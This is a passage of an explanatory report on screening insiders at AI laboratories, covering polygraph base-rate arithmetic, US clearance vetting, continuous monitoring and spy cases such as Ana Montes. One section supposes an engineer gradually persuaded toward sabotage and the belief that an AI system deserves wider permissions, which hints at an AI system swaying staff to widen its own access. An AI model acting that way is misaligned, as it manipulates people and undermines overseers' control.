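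A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while a person answers yes-or-no questions. It does not measure lying directly. In the type of test the department used, the examiner asks relevant questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets to someone unauthorized. The examiner also asks comparison questions that would make most people a little uneasy, such as whether they have ever stolen something small from work. A stronger bodily reaction to the relevant questions than to the comparison questions counts as a sign of possible deception. Before the test, the examiner may try to convince the person that the machine will detect any lie, sometimes with a rigged demonstration.

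The committee's main scientific objection was that the reactions a polygraph measures are not unique to lying and can also come from, for example, fear of a false accusation. The National Research Council concluded that screening makes this problem worse because the examiner does not know what the person might be hiding and has to ask general questions. Two people who have committed the same trivial breach may disagree about whether it counts, and react very differently. Some evidence also suggested that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already believe them guilty. An AI company that tested its Chinese researchers at a time of public suspicion might therefore get more false alarms from them than from their colleagues.

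Critics also doubted that the polygraph's supporters would ever supply better evidence. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that supporters had repeatedly failed to build a strong scientific case for the test, even as new uses spread.

The evidence about morale and hiring is weaker than the evidence about accuracy. The committee warned that polygraph screening could lower morale and productivity at the laboratories and drive away people with scarce skills, but it did not measure these effects. Measuring them would require comparing resignations and refused job offers before and after the tests began, or comparing staff who faced the tests with similar staff who did not. An AI company that introduced any intrusive check could collect such figures from the start.

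The Department of Energy later dropped the counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph, as a general condition of certification, according to its guide for staff. In 2018 the department explained that only people in posts it had designated after a risk assessment must complete one, at least every five years. One clause of the current rules still reads as if every candidate must do so, but the list of requirements limits the evaluation to designated posts. That list was unchanged in August 2026, according to eCFR's *General requirements for HRP certification*.

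### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council calculated the results of two polygraph settings for a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. One setting was suspicious enough to catch most of the spies, and the other was lenient enough to accuse few innocent people.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass | Spies as a share of all who fail |
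|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

The last column is calculated from the others. With the suspicious setting, 1,606 people fail and 8 of them are spies, or about 1 in 200. With the lenient setting, 41 people fail and 2 of them are spies, or about 1 in 20, but the other 8 spies pass and keep their jobs.

The share of flagged people who are spies depends on the base rate *b* (the proportion of spies in the group), the proportion *s* of spies who fail the test, and the proportion *f* of innocent people who fail it.

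Share = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the suspicious setting, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16. The formula gives 0.0008 ÷ 0.16064, or 0.5 percent.

This result is due to the low base rate. Before the test, the odds that any one employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent person (80 percent against 16 percent), so failing multiplies the odds by five, to about 1 to 200. A failed test is evidence of spying, but the initial odds are so low that the person is still almost certainly innocent. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were spies, the same test would catch 800 of them and flag 1,440 innocent people. About 36 percent of those who failed would then be spies. Detectives who test a few suspects after a crime are closer to this second case, and they can also ask about a specific event.

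Overall accuracy is misleading when so few employees are spies. The lenient setting classifies 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct 99.9 percent of the time and catch no spies. Passing the lenient test also only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar has a 90 percent chance of getting a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard statistical model gives a rough check on the committee's table. It assumes that the scores of liars and truthful people form two bell curves of equal width, and an index of 0.90 puts their averages about 1.8 standard deviations apart. With a threshold that 80 percent of liars fail, about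 1,660 innocent people also fail, compared with about 40 when only 20 percent of liars fail. Both results are close to the committee's, and rounding the number of spies to whole people can explain the small gaps.

The assumed accuracy was higher than the median index of 0.86 that the National Research Council found in 52 sets of laboratory results. At 0.86, catching eight spies in the same model would mean flagging about 2,460 innocent people. The committee thought that even these laboratory results overstated the test's accuracy in practice, because real tests vary much more in how examiners run them, whom they test and what they are investigating. All 57 of its accuracy studies concerned specific incidents, and only four imitated screening. The table also leaves out countermeasures, the mental and physical tricks that may help a trained spy pass. The number of spies is hypothetical too,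 and if the real proportion is lower than 1 in 1,000, a smaller share of the people who fail will be guilty.

The committee's evidence ends in 2003, and a better test could change the figures. To catch eight of the ten spies and have half of the people it flagged be guilty, a test could flag only eight of the 9,990 innocent people. Under the same model, that requires an index of about 0.998.

Doctors who screen healthy people with an imperfect test can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. The committee therefore advised agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for punishment. With the suspicious setting, investigators would have to examine 1,606 people to find eight spies, and they would miss the other two.

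At an AI laboratory with 200 people in covered posts, the suspicious setting would flag about 32 innocent people. If spies were as rare there as in the committee's example, the laboratory would most likely employ none, in which case everyone flagged would be innocent. The same arithmetic applies to any test for a rare condition, including software that searches employees' messages for signs of disloyalty.

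Gradual persuasion is a more basic problem for the polygraph, which is supposed to work by catching a conflict between what a person says and what they know to be true. A scientist who has slowly been won over but has not yet leaked or sabotaged anything can truthfully deny having done either. Even people who have done so can pass, as the American intelligence analyst Ana Montes did while spying for Cuba. An examiner could ask about beliefs instead, but would then have to predict a person's actions from them. The committee found no plausible theory even for the simpler task of predicting future leaks from past misconduct such as drug use.

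### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of polygraph screening reply that it protects secrets in ways the table leaves out. An employee who expects a test may decide not to break the rules, and a spy may decide not to apply. The test also prompts admissions. When an examiner says that someone seems to have a problem with a question, the person may volunteer something no background check would have found.

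The committee accepted that polygraphs probably have some value of this kind. However, the National Research Council found that the evidence for the admissions was plentiful but only anecdotal, and it found no direct scientific evidence of how useful the tests are. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is one. If people confess as readily to either, the benefit depends on the machine's reputation rather than its readings.

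Admissions are a poor measure of a polygraph program's success, because a program could produce a steady flow of confessions to small breaches and still miss every spy. The agencies that used polygraphs had not settled whether to judge a screening program by the serious violators it caught or by the admissions it produced, however minor. They also did not collect data from their own tests in a form that would let anyone calculate the tests' accuracy.

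A polygraph test that discourages spies may also discourage honest scientists who fear a false result. The scientists may be easier to discourage, because talented ones can usually find work elsewhere, while a spy may have been told to get into that particular laboratory.

An agency can limit the harm to honest staff by setting a lenient threshold for failing the polygraph. The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported that very few people failed their tests, and the committee pointed out that such programs must miss most of the deceptive people they test. It worried most that security officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions once everyone has passed.

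American law sharply limits polygraph tests by private employers. Even without that law, an AI company would be a bad place to rely on the polygraph's reputation for accuracy, because many of its researchers calculate false-positive rates at work and could check the committee's table themselves.

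## US security clearances and continuous vetting

Investigators collect a file on each applicant for a security clearance, and an adjudicator weighs it against written criteria. Most clearances do not require a polygraph. Computers then keep searching various records for signs of trouble for as long as the person holds the position. This system covers far more people than the nuclear programs do. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, reported in *Personnel Vetting* (2025) that it continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal year 2025. Some of them hold positions of public trust and never see classified information.

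### From sponsorship to access

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a 2026 RAND Corporation guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides the clearance process into six steps, starting with the job offer and sponsorship. A software engineer offered a job on a Top Secret system at a defence contractor, for example, must be an American citizen and can't apply for a clearance alone, because a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor them. An AI laboratory that does no classified work therefore can't get clearances for its staff on its own, although some proposals for securing AI companies rely on them.

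In the second step, the engineer fills in a long questionnaire on topics such as past homes, foreign contacts, arrests and drug use. They may also have to give fingerprints.

The agency then checks the answers against credit, citizenship and law enforcement databases, and may let the engineer start work before the full investigation ends. The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials leading federal vetting reform, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80 percent of workers don't have to wait for a final decision. The estimate is rough, since only about half of the agencies had supplied data the quarter before.

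In the fourth step, the background investigation, an investigator verifies the questionnaire, collects records and, for more sensitive posts, interviews the engineer and people who know them. In the fifth step, a trained adjudicator at the sponsoring agency, rather than the investigator, reads the file and decides whether the engineer is eligible.

Unlike a commander in the nuclear program, an adjudicator usually knows the applicant only from the file. This reduces the risk of favouritism or a personal grudge, but it also means the adjudicator can't sense when the person has changed. An AI laboratory could combine the two approaches by having a security specialist decide from the file and a manager report any later changes.

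Before an eligible engineer can see classified files, the agency must grant the clearance, and the engineer must sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work. Copying this need-to-know rule would help an AI laboratory with the "privilege creep" that Martin and Mercer described, because an employee who moved to another project would lose access even while remaining fully trusted. The last of the six steps is enrolment in continuous vetting.

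### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators across the government apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017. It contains 13 guidelines, each with a statement of the concern, examples of circumstances that raise it and conditions that may ease it. The last column below sorts the guidelines by coercion, allegiance and impairment, which is a simplification that the directive does not make.

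| Guideline | Main concern | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States | The person may support acts against the country or its government | Allegiance |
| Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad may divide loyalties or expose the person to pressure | Coercion and allegiance |
| Foreign preference | The person may put another country's interests first | Allegiance |
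| Sexual behaviour | Conduct may be criminal, show poor judgment or invite blackmail | Coercion |
| Personal conduct | Dishonesty or hidden misconduct may make the person untrustworthy or open to pressure | Coercion |
| Finances | Unresolved debt may tempt the person or give others leverage | Coercion |
| Alcohol | Heavy drinking may weaken judgment and self-control | Impairment |
| Drugs | Use may impair judgment and shows a willingness to break the law | Impairment |
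| Psychological conditions | Some conditions may affect judgment or reliability | Impairment |
| Criminal conduct | Past crimes cast doubt on willingness to follow rules | None directly |
| Handling protected information | Past carelessness or violations may recur | None directly |
| Outside activities | Other work may conflict with the duty to protect secrets | Allegiance |
| Use of information technology | Misuse of computers casts doubt on willingness to follow rules | None directly |

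Four of the 13 clearance guidelines relate to allegiance, which gets less attention in the nuclear manual. However, the guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference cover only ties to other countries, and the examples under outside activities mostly involve work for foreign interests. Only the first guideline, on allegiance to the United States, clearly covers someone who has turned against their duties for a domestic cause.

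### Weighing the whole person

In the companion guide *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, Walsh and colleagues explain that very few things automatically disqualify an applicant. Adjudicators apply the "whole person concept", considering the good and the bad in someone's life together. They ask how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was, why they did it and whether they took part willingly. They also consider whether the person has changed, whether the conduct is likely to recur and whether anyone could still use it to pressure them.

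Suppose two applicants each owe $30,000. The first fell behind after losing a job and is now following a repayment plan. The second ran up the debt by gambling and ignores letters from creditors. An adjudicator would be much more worried about the second applicant, who has shown poor judgment and may still be looking for money.

Current use of illegal drugs generally rules out a clearance, including marijuana in states that allow it. Past use doesn't necessarily disqualify someone who has stopped and doesn't intend to start again, which is milder than the nuclear program's rule on LSD. Seeking mental health treatment does not count against an applicant, and investigators may ask a therapist only for limited confirmation that the person is stable and reliable.

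The directive does not blacklist any country, and dual citizens can hold clearances, though individual agencies may set stricter requirements. Adjudicators ask whether a relationship abroad could divide the person's loyalties or let a foreign government put pressure on them. An AI laboratory could take the same approach, assessing researchers by their actual foreign ties rather than their citizenship.

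Honesty can reduce a security concern because it is evidence of good character and because it removes leverage. A blackmailer can't threaten to reveal an affair or a debt that the employer already knows about. Walsh and colleagues warn that hiding past drug use can be more damaging than the drug use.

Adjudicators still have a lot of discretion. One agency may accept a risk that another rejects, and officials have misjudged loyalty, clearing the spy Ana Montes and revoking the clearance of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. If a person's file contains no worrying facts, the whole-person method also gives the adjudicator nothing to mitigate and little reason to ask further questions.

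### The records that continuous vetting searches

The government used to reinvestigate people in sensitive posts every five or ten years. In 2020 officials began enrolling staff in national security posts in continuous vetting, and finished at the end of 2022, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. So the United States has largely built the kind of system that Martin called aspirational for Britain.

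Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of information that the system reviews:

- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit
- public records
- information specific to the agency, including on eligibility

Higher-risk posts bring more checks. Everyone enrolled must also complete an updated questionnaire every five years.

Because automated searches can find only what somebody has recorded, staff must report changes themselves. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management issued jointly, give them three business days in most circumstances. Even people in low-risk posts must report a new name, address or citizenship, an arrest or criminal charge, a restraining order, illegal drug use and drug treatment. An agency can require more, such as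 advance notice of foreign trips.

According to the two offices, asking people directly gives employees a chance to explain a problem and may allow the agency to help. Supervisors and colleagues can also report concerns, which agencies must consider alongside computer alerts, security incidents and yearly vetting appraisals. A person who refuses to self-report or take part in the appraisals may lose access to classified information.

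The employing agency decides whether each alert from the system needs more investigation and whether the person should keep their post. If an alert suggests a serious and imminent threat to someone, the agency must act immediately.

An AI laboratory could copy the self-reporting rules and yearly appraisals more easily than the searches, because it has no access to the government's terrorism and law enforcement files. It could check court records and, with an employee's consent, credit reports, but these mostly reveal crime and debt.

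### Enrolments, alerts and consequences

Walsh and colleagues write that every federal employee, contractor and member of the armed services is now enrolled in continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a lower figure, 78 percent of the whole workforce for April to June 2026. Those not yet enrolled are outside the national security posts. Agencies had enrolled 54 percent of staff in non-sensitive public trust posts, and the council does not expect to offer continuous vetting for low-risk posts until September 2027.

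Continuous vetting alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting*, testimony by Alissa Czyz (2026), a director at the audit agency GAO. The number of people enrolled also grew, so the increase doesn't show that the workforce became less trustworthy.

Many alerts concern something the person or a colleague has already reported. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article by the job board ClearedJobs.Net, reports about 1.13 new alerts, meaning alerts about matters not already reported, per 100 people enrolled in the last quarter of 2025. It also says the total number of alerts had begun to fall. At that rate, an AI laboratory with 200 people in covered posts would get about nine new alerts a year. The real number could be quite different, because the laboratory's staff would differ from the federal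 workforce and the laboratory would be able to search fewer records.

The council calls an alert "actionable" if nobody had already reported the matter, whether or not anyone acted on the alert. Its regular measures include the number of alerts and the share that were new, but not the number that ended in a suspension or a lost clearance. The closest figure in its reports is the number of alerts awaiting further investigation, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Those cases were still open, so the figure doesn't measure how many people proved to be a risk.

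The best evidence for continuous vetting is that it collects information sooner. The Department of Defense says it now collects potentially adverse information three years earlier on average for people with Top Secret clearances, and seven years earlier for those with Secret clearances, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

Continuous vetting is certain to find some problems sooner than periodic reviews do. If problems arise evenly over time, reviews every five years find them after an average of two and a half years, and reviews every ten years find them after five, so a system that found them instantly would save that much time. The department's figures are higher, perhaps because many of the old reviews ran late, but the council did not explain how the department calculated them. The figures also cover all potentially adverse information, most of which may have nothing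 to do with spying or sabotage.

Finding records sooner does not prove that the government prevented harm. In 2017 GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence plan how to measure the program's performance. GAO warned that without a plan, the office could not ensure that automated checks were effectively identifying national security risks. In 2021 GAO found that the office had still not assessed performance and would not do so until the program was fully in place. GAO then suggested that Congress consider requiring performance measures.

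The underlying data are also poor. GAO later examined figures, including some on continuous vetting, that seven agencies had reported for one quarter of fiscal 2024. Those agencies cover more than 90 percent of people with clearances. According to ClearanceJobs, much of the data that officials use to judge the clearance system's speed and effectiveness was incomplete, inaccurate or both.

Officials could better test continuous vetting by checking whether it had produced alerts about people before the government caught them spying or leaking, and how often it produced similar alerts about colleagues who did nothing wrong. They could also follow a sample of alerts to see how many led agencies to remove someone. Neither method would count people the checks deterred, but together they would show much more than the number of alerts does.

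Alerts can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In September 2026, LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programs, ExecutiveGov reported. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information about how it manages and resolves alerts. An AI laboratory could limit this harm by setting a deadline for resolving each alert and telling the employee once it is resolved.

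### Delay, spending and lost applicants

In early 2025, an initial Top Secret clearance took an average of 206 days from start to finish, according to Czyz, against a goal of 114 days. A year later, the average for high-risk posts, which include those requiring a Top Secret clearance, had fallen to 148 days. Both averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

The investigation is the longest stage. It took an average of 82 days for high-risk posts and 57 days for moderate-risk posts from April to June 2026, the first quarter for which the Performance Accountability Council counted every case. Excluding the slowest tenth of cases, the averages were 67 and 49 days.

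Continuous vetting can slow hiring, because investigators must follow up many of the alerts. DCSA's backlog of open investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the April to June quarter. The Performance Accountability Council attributes this partly to alerts that need further investigation and partly to a surge of new requests. A laboratory that adopted continuous checks would also need staff to follow up alerts.

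The Defense Department began developing a new computer system for vetting in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but now aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027. Czyz reported that the department had spent $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024 on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and that it expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. The new system also handles ordinary background investigations, so continuous vetting accounts for only part of these sums. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said that delays to the new system had disrupted their move to continuous vetting.

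Nobody seems to know how many people the process drives away. The Performance Accountability Council writes that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid the vetting, but it gives no number. It plans to start surveying people in December 2027 about their experience of vetting, though the survey would probably miss those who never applied. Losing candidates may be the most important drawback for an AI laboratory, since a researcher with offers from several companies may not wait five months for a decision.

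### Background questions and stolen files

The main legal challenge to background checks of this kind came from people who did not work with secrets. Employees of the California Institute of Technology, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, had long worked at the laboratory without government background investigations. When NASA began to require them, 28 employees in low-risk posts sued. They objected to a question about treatment or counselling for drug use, and to a form that asked landlords, former employers and others whether they had any reason to doubt the person's honesty. They argued that these questions violated a constitutional right to keep personal information private.

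In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against contract workers who claimed that the government's background-check questions violated a constitutional right to informational privacy. Six justices assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects such a right. They held that the questions were reasonable for an employer to ask and that a federal law, the Privacy Act, gave enough protection against disclosure of the answers. The other two said that no such right exists. The ruling concerned a claim against the government, so it doesn't give private AI companies general permission to ask the same questions.

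Four years later, hackers broke into the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background investigations. The legal limits on disclosure that had reassured the justices did not stop the theft. Czyz says the hackers compromised the vetting files of over 22 million federal employees and contractors, while an older GAO page, *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process*, counts 21.5 million people in the investigation files.

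The stolen files were especially sensitive because they contained applicants' answers to questions about debts, drug use, arrests and relatives abroad, which someone might use to pressure them. The government collected this information partly to protect its staff from coercion, but it could make coercion easier for a foreign intelligence service.

The theft also disrupted vetting for years. According to the Performance Accountability Council, it sharply reduced the personnel office's capacity to investigate. By 2018 the backlog had reached about 725,000 cases. Top Secret clearances took 411 days before reforms reduced the delay.

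A laboratory that screened its staff would create a smaller file of the same kind, at a company that foreign spies already target. The laboratory could reduce the danger by recording only whether each person passed and deleting the details after any appeal, but a later reviewer would then have less to compare with the person's present behaviour.

### Whether any record would show a change of belief

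Suppose the engineer, like the missile officer described earlier, has a friend who gradually persuades them that sabotaging their project would be right. The friend is American and has no criminal record, and the engineer has not taken money, broken the law or traveled.

Credit reports, suspicious financial transactions, criminal records and foreign travel would show nothing. Public records would help only if the new belief had led to something like a lawsuit. A terrorism check might produce an alert if the friend belonged to a violent group the government already knew about, but not if the friend was simply persuasive. Agency-specific information could include a remark by a supervisor who had noticed the change.

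The questionnaire would probably not help either. Officials redrafted it to clarify what people must disclose about taking part in violent extremism, but the engineer has not joined anything or used violence. People must report events that change an earlier answer, such as an arrest or a new address, within three days. A change of mind would not alter any of the answers listed for low-risk posts, and the extra questions for sensitive posts, such as those on foreign contacts, would not cover an American friend.

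An adjudicator who somehow learned of the engineer's views could act on them. The allegiance guideline covers sympathy with people who try to influence the government by force or other illegal means, so it could apply to someone who approves of sabotage. It would be much harder to apply it to a belief that involves no illegal act, such as the view that an AI system deserves wider permissions. An AI system made by an American company would not count as a foreign contact, however much the engineer talked to it.

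Reports from colleagues and the yearly appraisals are therefore the most likely sources of a warning. Agencies write their own guidance on what colleagues should report. If agencies asked staff to report each other's opinions, they would receive reports about many loyal employees who merely disagreed with a policy, and staff might stop voicing their doubts at work, where a supervisor could hear them.

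## Judging convictions: Ana Montes and Robert Oppenheimer

American officials have made opposite mistakes when judging what people believe. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the armed forces. She spied because she thought American policy in Latin America was immoral. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear program, withdrew his clearance even though its own hearing board had found him loyal.

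### How Montes passed every check

The most detailed official account of the checks on Montes is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Its investigators gathered more than 250,000 pages of records and interviewed Montes and 78 current and former officials.

| Date | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
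| March 1980 | The FBI investigates Montes, a clerk at the Justice Department | She becomes eligible for Top Secret material |
| December 1984 | She agrees to work with Cuban intelligence | Nobody notices |
| September 1985 | DIA hires her without a polygraph or psychological assessment | She gets an interim clearance |
| February 1986 | DIA gives her access to more restricted intelligence before finishing its own investigation | The waiver relies partly on the 1980 investigation |
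| June 1986 | DIA's background investigation ends and raises several concerns | She keeps her job and access |
| 1991 | DIA reinvestigates her, and she admits a false statement on her application | She keeps her access |
| By 1994 | She takes a polygraph test | She passes |
| April 1996 | A colleague reports her | An investigator can't confirm the suspicion |
| March 1997 | DIA finishes another reinvestigation | It records no concerns |
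| October 2000 | DIA investigators tell the FBI that she fits the profile of an unidentified Cuban spy | The FBI investigates |
| September 2001 | The FBI arrests her | She later pleads guilty and receives 25 years in prison |

While she worked at the Justice Department and took graduate classes at Johns Hopkins University, Montes formed the convictions that led her to spy. By her own account, she had not been politically aware as an undergraduate. Her courses on Latin America persuaded her that the United States was wrong to support the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 hardened her view. Most of her classmates and professors also thought the policy was unjust, so a test for this opinion would have flagged much of the department.

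In the summer of 1984 a fellow student asked Montes to meet some friends who needed Spanish news articles translated. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, identifies the student as Marta Velazquez, whom Cuba had recruited the year before. That December, at a dinner in New York with a Cuban official, Montes agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua through the Cubans. The following March the two women travelled secretly to Cuba, where their training included practice polygraph tests.

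Montes was already working for Cuba when she applied to DIA in June 1985, so her time there tests whether an employer can detect a conviction an applicant already holds. At the Justice Department, however, she changed after the FBI had approved her, and DIA's February 1986 waiver relied partly on an investigation done before the change. Velazquez doesn't seem to have needed to persuade her of much, since Montes had formed her opinions in ordinary classes and Velazquez offered her a way to act on them.

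Montes left little for the usual checks to detect at DIA. She memorized intelligence instead of taking documents home, and searched the computer system only for topics she could explain as part of her job. She owned one modest flat, and investigators found no credible evidence that Cuba had paid her sums like those Russia paid other well-known spies. In her early years, her supervisors were told to look for problems such as heavy drinking, debt, arrests and foreign contacts, and they certified that they knew of no security problems. She was also very good at her work, and in the 1990s the head of American intelligence gave her one of its highest awards.

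Montes did not completely hide her politics. One supervisor knew she leaned left but never questioned her loyalty. Another defended her attendance at discussion groups on Cuba, telling the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "being exposed to multiple ways of thinking makes a person a better analyst." That is a sensible view for the head of a research team, and it would be right about almost everyone who attended such meetings.

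### Which check could have caught her

DIA had its best chance to remove Montes in June 1986. The background investigation found that she had claimed a master's degree that Johns Hopkins had not yet awarded, and a former colleague at the Justice Department suggested that her opposition to U.S. policy on Nicaragua made her disloyal. Because she was still on probation, the agency could have dismissed her fairly easily, and it considered doing so. But officials could not agree on whether she was a security problem or a personnel problem, and after discussions and informal notes, nobody took formal action.

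DIA could have acted on Montes's false claim to a degree without judging her politics. However, she had finished the coursework, and the university awarded the degree in 1988, after she paid a debt. Many loyal people exaggerate on job applications, so dismissing her would have removed a spy largely by luck. An AI laboratory could still learn from the confusion by naming one person who must decide what to do about any concern that falls between security and personnel.

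The interview about her loyalty may even have helped her. Montes told the investigator that as a citizen she had a right to criticize her government's policies, which was true. She later said the interview taught her to be much more careful about voicing her opinions.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General recommended that DIA polygraph applicants for jobs with access to Top Secret material, as the CIA and the National Security Agency already did. Montes knew in 1985 that DIA did not test applicants. The inspectors also pointed to four other spies, including Jonathan Pollard, who would have avoided jobs that required a test. A test requirement might have kept Montes out of DIA, but she was also applying to other agencies, and one of them offered her a job. The case that a test would have exposed her is weaker, because polygraphs make errors, she practiced for the test in Cuba,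 and she later passed one. Nobody could re-examine that test later because DIA kept polygraph charts for only 90 days.

The colleague who reported her in April 1996 came closest to the truth. Two months earlier, Cuban fighters had shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before the shootdown, Montes had arranged for American officials to meet members of a research institute who had just visited Cuba, and one of those members later told the press that Washington shared the blame. The colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged these events with her help. He also knew that she opposed American policy on Cuba and had heard that she left the Pentagon early during the crisis after an upsetting phone call.

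DIA did not interview Montes about this until November. She first thought the interview was a routine reinvestigation, and relaxed when she learned that the questions concerned the planes. Other officials who knew about the meeting supported her account, and the investigator could not confirm the colleague's suspicion. It rested on some odd behaviour, a coincidence and a political opinion, and an investigator would usually be right to clear someone on that evidence.

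The clues that led to Montes's arrest came from outside the screening system, and one Defense Department official told the inspectors that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky." By 1998 the FBI was trying to identify a Cuban agent who had apparently travelled to the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Investigators at first thought the spy worked for the CIA, but in 2000 DIA investigators matched the profile to Montes. Scott Carmichael, who had interviewed her in 1996, describes in his memoir *True Believer* (2007) how he recognized her name while checking which employees had travelled to the base. The colleague's report had not exposed her, but because of it Carmichael remembered her when better evidence arrived.

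An AI laboratory has no spies inside foreign intelligence services, so it would depend on the government to share clues from such sources. The laboratory could make those clues more useful by keeping a short record of inconclusive reports, though this would take some privacy from the innocent people in them. It would also have to decide how much of the record employees could see. In 1992 Montes used a privacy law to request her own security file, then photographed the investigators' reports and passed them to Cuba.

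### Spies who began after being cleared

Montes's case is weak evidence of how often cleared people turn to spying. Herbig used published information to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, and grouped them by when they began. In the table, the number who held a clearance combines her figures for each clearance level.

| Began | People | Held a clearance when they began | Held none | Unknown | Money was a motive |
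|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 (75%) | 12 | 5 | 41% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 (68%) | 21 | 3 | 45% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 (55%) | 29 | 1 | 28% |

Altogether, 138 of the 209, or about two-thirds, held a clearance when they began. They had passed vetting before they committed the offence, which supports Martin and Mercer's claim that most insiders become active after joining. It does not prove that their views changed after the vetting, because some may have held the same grievances or loyalties all along and acted only when an opportunity came.

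Money became a less common motive after 1990 but remained the most common one. Divided loyalties came second, at 22 percent. About two-thirds of this group received no payment, so a credit check would not have found any income from spying. Some of them may have gone unpaid only because they were caught early, since the authorities intercepted a quarter of the group before they could pass on anything.

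Part of the shift may reflect a change in whom the government prosecutes. Nearly everyone in the two earlier groups had committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing protected defence information to a foreign government. That share fell to 78 percent in the latest group, as prosecutors pursued more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws. The groups are also small, so a few cases can shift the percentages, and they exclude spies who were never caught. "Divided loyalties" need not result from gradual persuasion either, since someone may have felt attached to another country since childhood.

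Foreign intelligence services, relatives or friends recruited about 40 percent of the people who began spying after 1989. Relatives or friends accounted for four in ten of those recruitments, or roughly one in six of everyone who began in that period. Many checks screen for contact with foreign officials, but they may miss a first approach from a brother or an old classmate.

One case shows how a relationship can change a cleared person's behaviour even when no money is involved. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii and held a Top Secret clearance. In 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference, and they became lovers. She asked for help with her research, and he began taking classified documents home to answer her questions. The press called it a "honey trap," but prosecutors never charged her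 or revealed her name. Bishop reported the contact, as required, but changed her name to a masculine form. Checking her identity might have uncovered the lie even if no one suspected that his loyalties had changed.

The 62 people without a clearance also matter to an AI laboratory. Of these, 21 had an accomplice with access, and 10 relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see. A laboratory's screening would not normally cover an employee's spouse. It would also usually end when the employee left, although a researcher who resigns still remembers how the company trains its models.

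### The critical path to insider harm

Many insider-threat programs try to spot trouble earlier by using the "critical path" model, which Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers set out in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015. It describes four kinds of factor that tend to build up before an insider causes harm:

- Predispositions, such as a mental disorder, poor social skills or a history of breaking rules.
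- Stress, such as a divorce, a debt or a missed promotion.
- Concerning behaviour, such as threats, security violations or suspicious travel.
- A poor response by the organization, which may ignore the behaviour or handle it so harshly that the person becomes angrier.

An engineer who has always struggled with criticism might lose a promotion and begin shouting at colleagues. If the manager ignores the shouting, or humiliates the engineer in front of the team, the engineer may retaliate by damaging the company's systems. The manager might prevent this by stepping in earlier, either by offering help or by calmly warning the engineer and reducing their access. The model's most useful idea is that employers can change how they respond, even though they can't change an employee's personality.

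The evidence comes mainly from studies of people who had already done harm. Shaw's earlier study with Lynn Fischer, *Ten Tales of Betrayal* (2005), examined ten cases in which technical staff had attacked or abused their employers' computer systems. Such studies can show that a pattern recurs among offenders, but to show that it predicts harm, researchers would also have to count the similar employees who had the same troubles and did nothing wrong.

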